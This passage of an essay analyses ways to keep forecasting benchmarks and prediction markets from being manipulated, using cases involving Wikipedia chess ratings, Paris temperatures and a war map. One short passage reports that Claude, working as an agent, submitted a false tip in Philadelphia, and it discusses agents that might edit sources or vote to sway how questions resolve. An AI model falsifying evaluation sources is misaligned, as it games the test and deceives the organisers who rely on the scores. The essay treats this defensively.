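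Adding a second source does not always prevent manipulation. Other exchanges would not have corrected the Bitcoin price, because pushing the price on one exchange quickly moves it on the others. At Beit Shemesh, some of the other reports were copies of Fabian's. Voters on the minerals deal already had plenty of accurate reporting and still chose the wrong answer. Requiring two sources can also rule out some questions, such as those about Chatbot Arena's ranking, because no other website can independently confirm what its voters think.

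### Random reading times

A brief false value is much less useful to a forger who doesn't know when the resolver will read the source. If a Bitcoin contract ended at a random second within a one-minute window, a push that raised the price for ten seconds would cover the closing moment only about one time in six. Polymarket's 60-second average also cuts the push's effect to about a sixth, but the result doesn't depend on which second is chosen.

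Random selection may also have protected a weather lottery in the early 20th century. A syndicate in Albany sold up to 20,000 tickets a day on temperatures in randomly chosen cities. If the cities were drawn late enough, nobody would have known which city's weather official to bribe.

Random timing would have required different questions in two of the Polymarket cases. The Myrnohrad contract paid out if the intersection turned red at any time before the deadline, and the Paris contracts used the highest reading of the day, so a brief error counted whenever it happened. The organiser would have had to ask about the map or the temperature at the randomly chosen moment.

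Reading the source at a random time gives little protection against a false figure that stays up for weeks, a vote controlled by an interested party, or a reporter who gives in to threats. The method is easy to run, but forecasters need proof that the organiser didn't draw several random times and keep the one that gave the most convenient answer.

### Human review, annulment and bonds

A person who compared the Myrnohrad mark with that day's news would have had good reason to reject it, and a person who looked at the Paris data might have questioned a five-degree jump on a cooling evening. A reviewer with no bet on the minerals market could have annulled it or resolved it as no. But checking the roughly 16,000 Bitcoin contracts traded in eight weeks would take about 3,500 hours at the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues measured.

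Checking only the surprising answers would take less work. Both the yes answer on Myrnohrad and the winning Paris bet of April 15 had market probabilities below 1%. Suppose an organiser reviews every question whose declared answer had a market probability below 2% the day before. If the prices are accurate, this should flag at most about 2% of questions, or five of the 250 market questions in a ForecastBench set. Reviewing five would take about an hour.

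Unusual betting could also trigger a review. The two Paris contracts attracted a total of about $1.4 million in bets, each more than double the usual amount for daily Paris temperatures that month. Neither trigger would work for a Wikipedia question that nobody bets on. The price trigger would also miss a false result that the market had considered fairly likely.

Review works badly in the Beit Shemesh case, because the reviewer would probably have trusted Fabian's article and any correction he made to it. An organiser also has to limit annulments, because a forecaster facing a bad score may try to cause one.

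Bonded disputes are meant to expose errors without a paid reviewer. On Polymarket, someone has to notice the error within two hours and risk about $750 to dispute it. No dispute stopped the payouts in the Paris or Myrnohrad cases. The minerals market did go to a vote, but the voters chose the wrong outcome.

The vote can also take a long time. According to PolymarketGuide, an answer needs 65% of the votes. If none reaches that level, there is another round, and a single large holder can swing it by changing sides. The guide also describes "dispute hunting", where people challenge answers on technicalities.

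A benchmark should probably let people file complaints for free, as Metaculus does. A $750 bond discourages frivolous disputes, but it would also discourage the weather enthusiasts and chess fans who are most likely to spot a false figure and have no money at stake.

### Hidden questions and agents that can only read

Forecasters have to see the questions they answer, but an organiser can hide which ones will be scored. Suppose a contest asks 500 questions and later scores 100 of them, chosen at random. A forger who falsifies the answer to one question has only a one in five chance of affecting the scores.

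This sounds like a large improvement, but each scored question also carries five times as much weight. If a false answer moves the gap between two forecasters by 1.4 on one question, its expected effect on the gap between their averages is

1/5 × 1.4/100 = 0.0028.

Scoring all 500 would give 1.4/500, which is the same. Hiding the scored questions therefore doesn't reduce the average benefit of an edit.

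Scoring only a random fifth of the questions makes a forger take more risks. The forger has to falsify five answers to affect one scored question on average. If each edit has a 10% chance of being caught, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five is caught. The drawback is that the organiser discards four-fifths of the forecasts, which makes the random error in the average scores about 2.2 times as large.

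Short notice has smaller drawbacks. ForecastBench gives teams one day's notice, which Karger and colleagues chose partly to leave less time to game the system. This makes it harder to falsify a starting figure, but a team still has at least a week to change the later one. Neither kind of secrecy would have prevented the Polymarket cases, because bettors have to know what they are betting on.

Denying agents write access would have stopped Claude from submitting the false tip in Philadelphia. It would also stop an agent from editing a Wikipedia table or voting on Chatbot Arena. It would not have prevented the incidents involving the map, the threats or the thermometer, because the known or suspected culprits were people.

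The block has to cover all the agent's internet traffic, not just its browsing tool. It will also prevent some legitimate research, because many public databases require visitors to submit a search form. An organiser could allow those sites individually, though this would take some work.

To catch what the block misses, an organiser could compare the agents' logs with the edit histories of the pages behind the 50 or so Wikipedia questions in each ForecastBench set, looking for an edit made just after an agent opened the page. This works best when the organiser runs the agents, because a team that runs its own system can leave the page visit out of the logs it hands over or have someone make the edit from another computer.

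### The chess question, rewritten

ForecastBench's chess question asked whether Sarasadat Khademalsharieh's rating on Wikipedia would be at least 1% higher on certain later dates than on July 21, 2024. The first improvement is to set the starting figure in advance. The benchmark had already recorded a rating of 2,489 on July 12, so the question could ask whether her listed rating would be at least 2,514 on those later dates. Nobody could then change the answer by lowering the figure on July 21, and forecasters could check the threshold before answering.

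The next step is to make the later reading harder to falsify by having the program read the page once, at a random time of day. A forger can time an edit to match a known hour, but with a random reading, a false rating that stands for six hours that day has a 25% chance of being read.

The program could instead read the page once a day for seven days and use the median, which is the middle value when the readings are put in order. A false rating would then have to appear in at least four readings, so it would need to be present on at least four days. These are the chances that a false rating decides the answer, assuming it is on the page on the resolution date and the true rating stays the same:

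| How long the false rating stands | One reading at a known hour | One reading at a random time | Median of seven readings at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours on one day | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Six hours a day for seven days | 100% | 25% | 7% |
| Twelve hours a day for seven days | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Eighteen hours a day for seven days | 100% | 75% | 93% |
| All day on four days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

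The times still need to be random. If all seven readings came at a known hour, a forger could succeed with four edits of a few minutes each.

Because Wikipedia keeps a page's history, the organiser can wait until the seven days are over to choose which times to check. A program could then use the next draw of a public lottery and a formula published in advance to pick a time on each day, and look up the version that was live at that time. No one could know in advance when to make an edit, and anyone could repeat the calculation to check the organiser's honesty.

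The median works well against brief edits but poorly against edits that nobody notices. In P. D. Magnus's test, at least half of the false claims lasted more than 48 hours. A false rating on a page that few people watch might easily last four days, so relying on the median alone would be risky.

The chess federation's own list would be a better source. The question could be "Will FIDE's standard rating list for October 2024 give Sarasadat Khademalsharieh a rating of at least 2,514?" A false figure on Wikipedia could then no longer change the answer. The benchmark could include the same question for the August and January lists, but it would have to drop the July 28 version, because the July list was already public when forecasts were due. That is the main loss in coverage, and it is small because the seven-day question mostly tested whether volunteers would update a table.

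The program could still compare FIDE's figure with the Wikipedia median. If both gave the same answer, the program would settle the question, and otherwise a person would investigate. A false edit to Wikipedia would then only trigger a human check. Checking a tenth of the 50 Wikipedia questions in a set would take about an hour.

Even this version couldn't detect arranged games. FIDE's formula gives an established player at this level five points for beating an equally rated opponent, so five arranged wins would raise a rating from 2,489 to 2,514. The official list and Wikipedia would both correctly show the new rating, because the event itself would have changed. Arranging the games would require the cooperation of several strong players, which is much harder to get than a Wikipedia account.

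The same approach should work for many of the benchmark's other sports questions, because governing bodies usually publish their own results. Sport accounted for 137 of the 428 Wikipedia questions in the original bank. Another 215 were about healthcare and biology. The organisers would need to find an official source for each group of these questions or keep relying on Wikipedia.

### Recalculating the ranking without each source

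Recalculating a benchmark's scores without one source shows how much its ranking depends on that source. ForecastBench publishes its questions, forecasts and answers, each labeled by source, along with its code, so outsiders can do this.

Suppose two systems have these average Brier scores on the five dataset sources. The numbers are invented:

| | ACLED | DBnomics | FRED | Wikipedia | Yahoo! Finance | Average |
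|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.160 |
| System B | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.168 |

System A has a better average score than System B, and leaving out ACLED, DBnomics, FRED or Yahoo! Finance doesn't change that. But without Wikipedia, B does better, scoring 0.180 to A's 0.190 (lower is better).

The organisers could use this to decide which page histories to examine first. It wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated, because System A might simply be better at judging how often Wikipedia tables change. Across 50 Wikipedia questions, A's advantage adds up to 4 points, which five false answers worth 0.8 points each would explain.

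The check has limits. Leaving out a fifth of the questions makes the random error about 12% larger, and two nearly tied systems may swap places by chance. The benchmark should therefore publish a confidence interval with each recalculated gap. A forger who spread false answers across several sources might also escape notice, though they would have to falsify more than Wikipedia.

ForecastBench's labels for market questions are too broad because they identify the platform, so a question settled by ISW's map and one settled by a Paris thermometer would both be labelled "Polymarket". The question files also include the platform's resolution criteria, which a program could use to find the underlying source. The organisers could then publish one ranking without questions that depend on ISW's map, and another without those that went to a UMA vote.

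ForecastBench also keeps earlier versions of its answer files. Anyone can search them for an answer that changed from no to yes and back, and check what was on the source page at the time.
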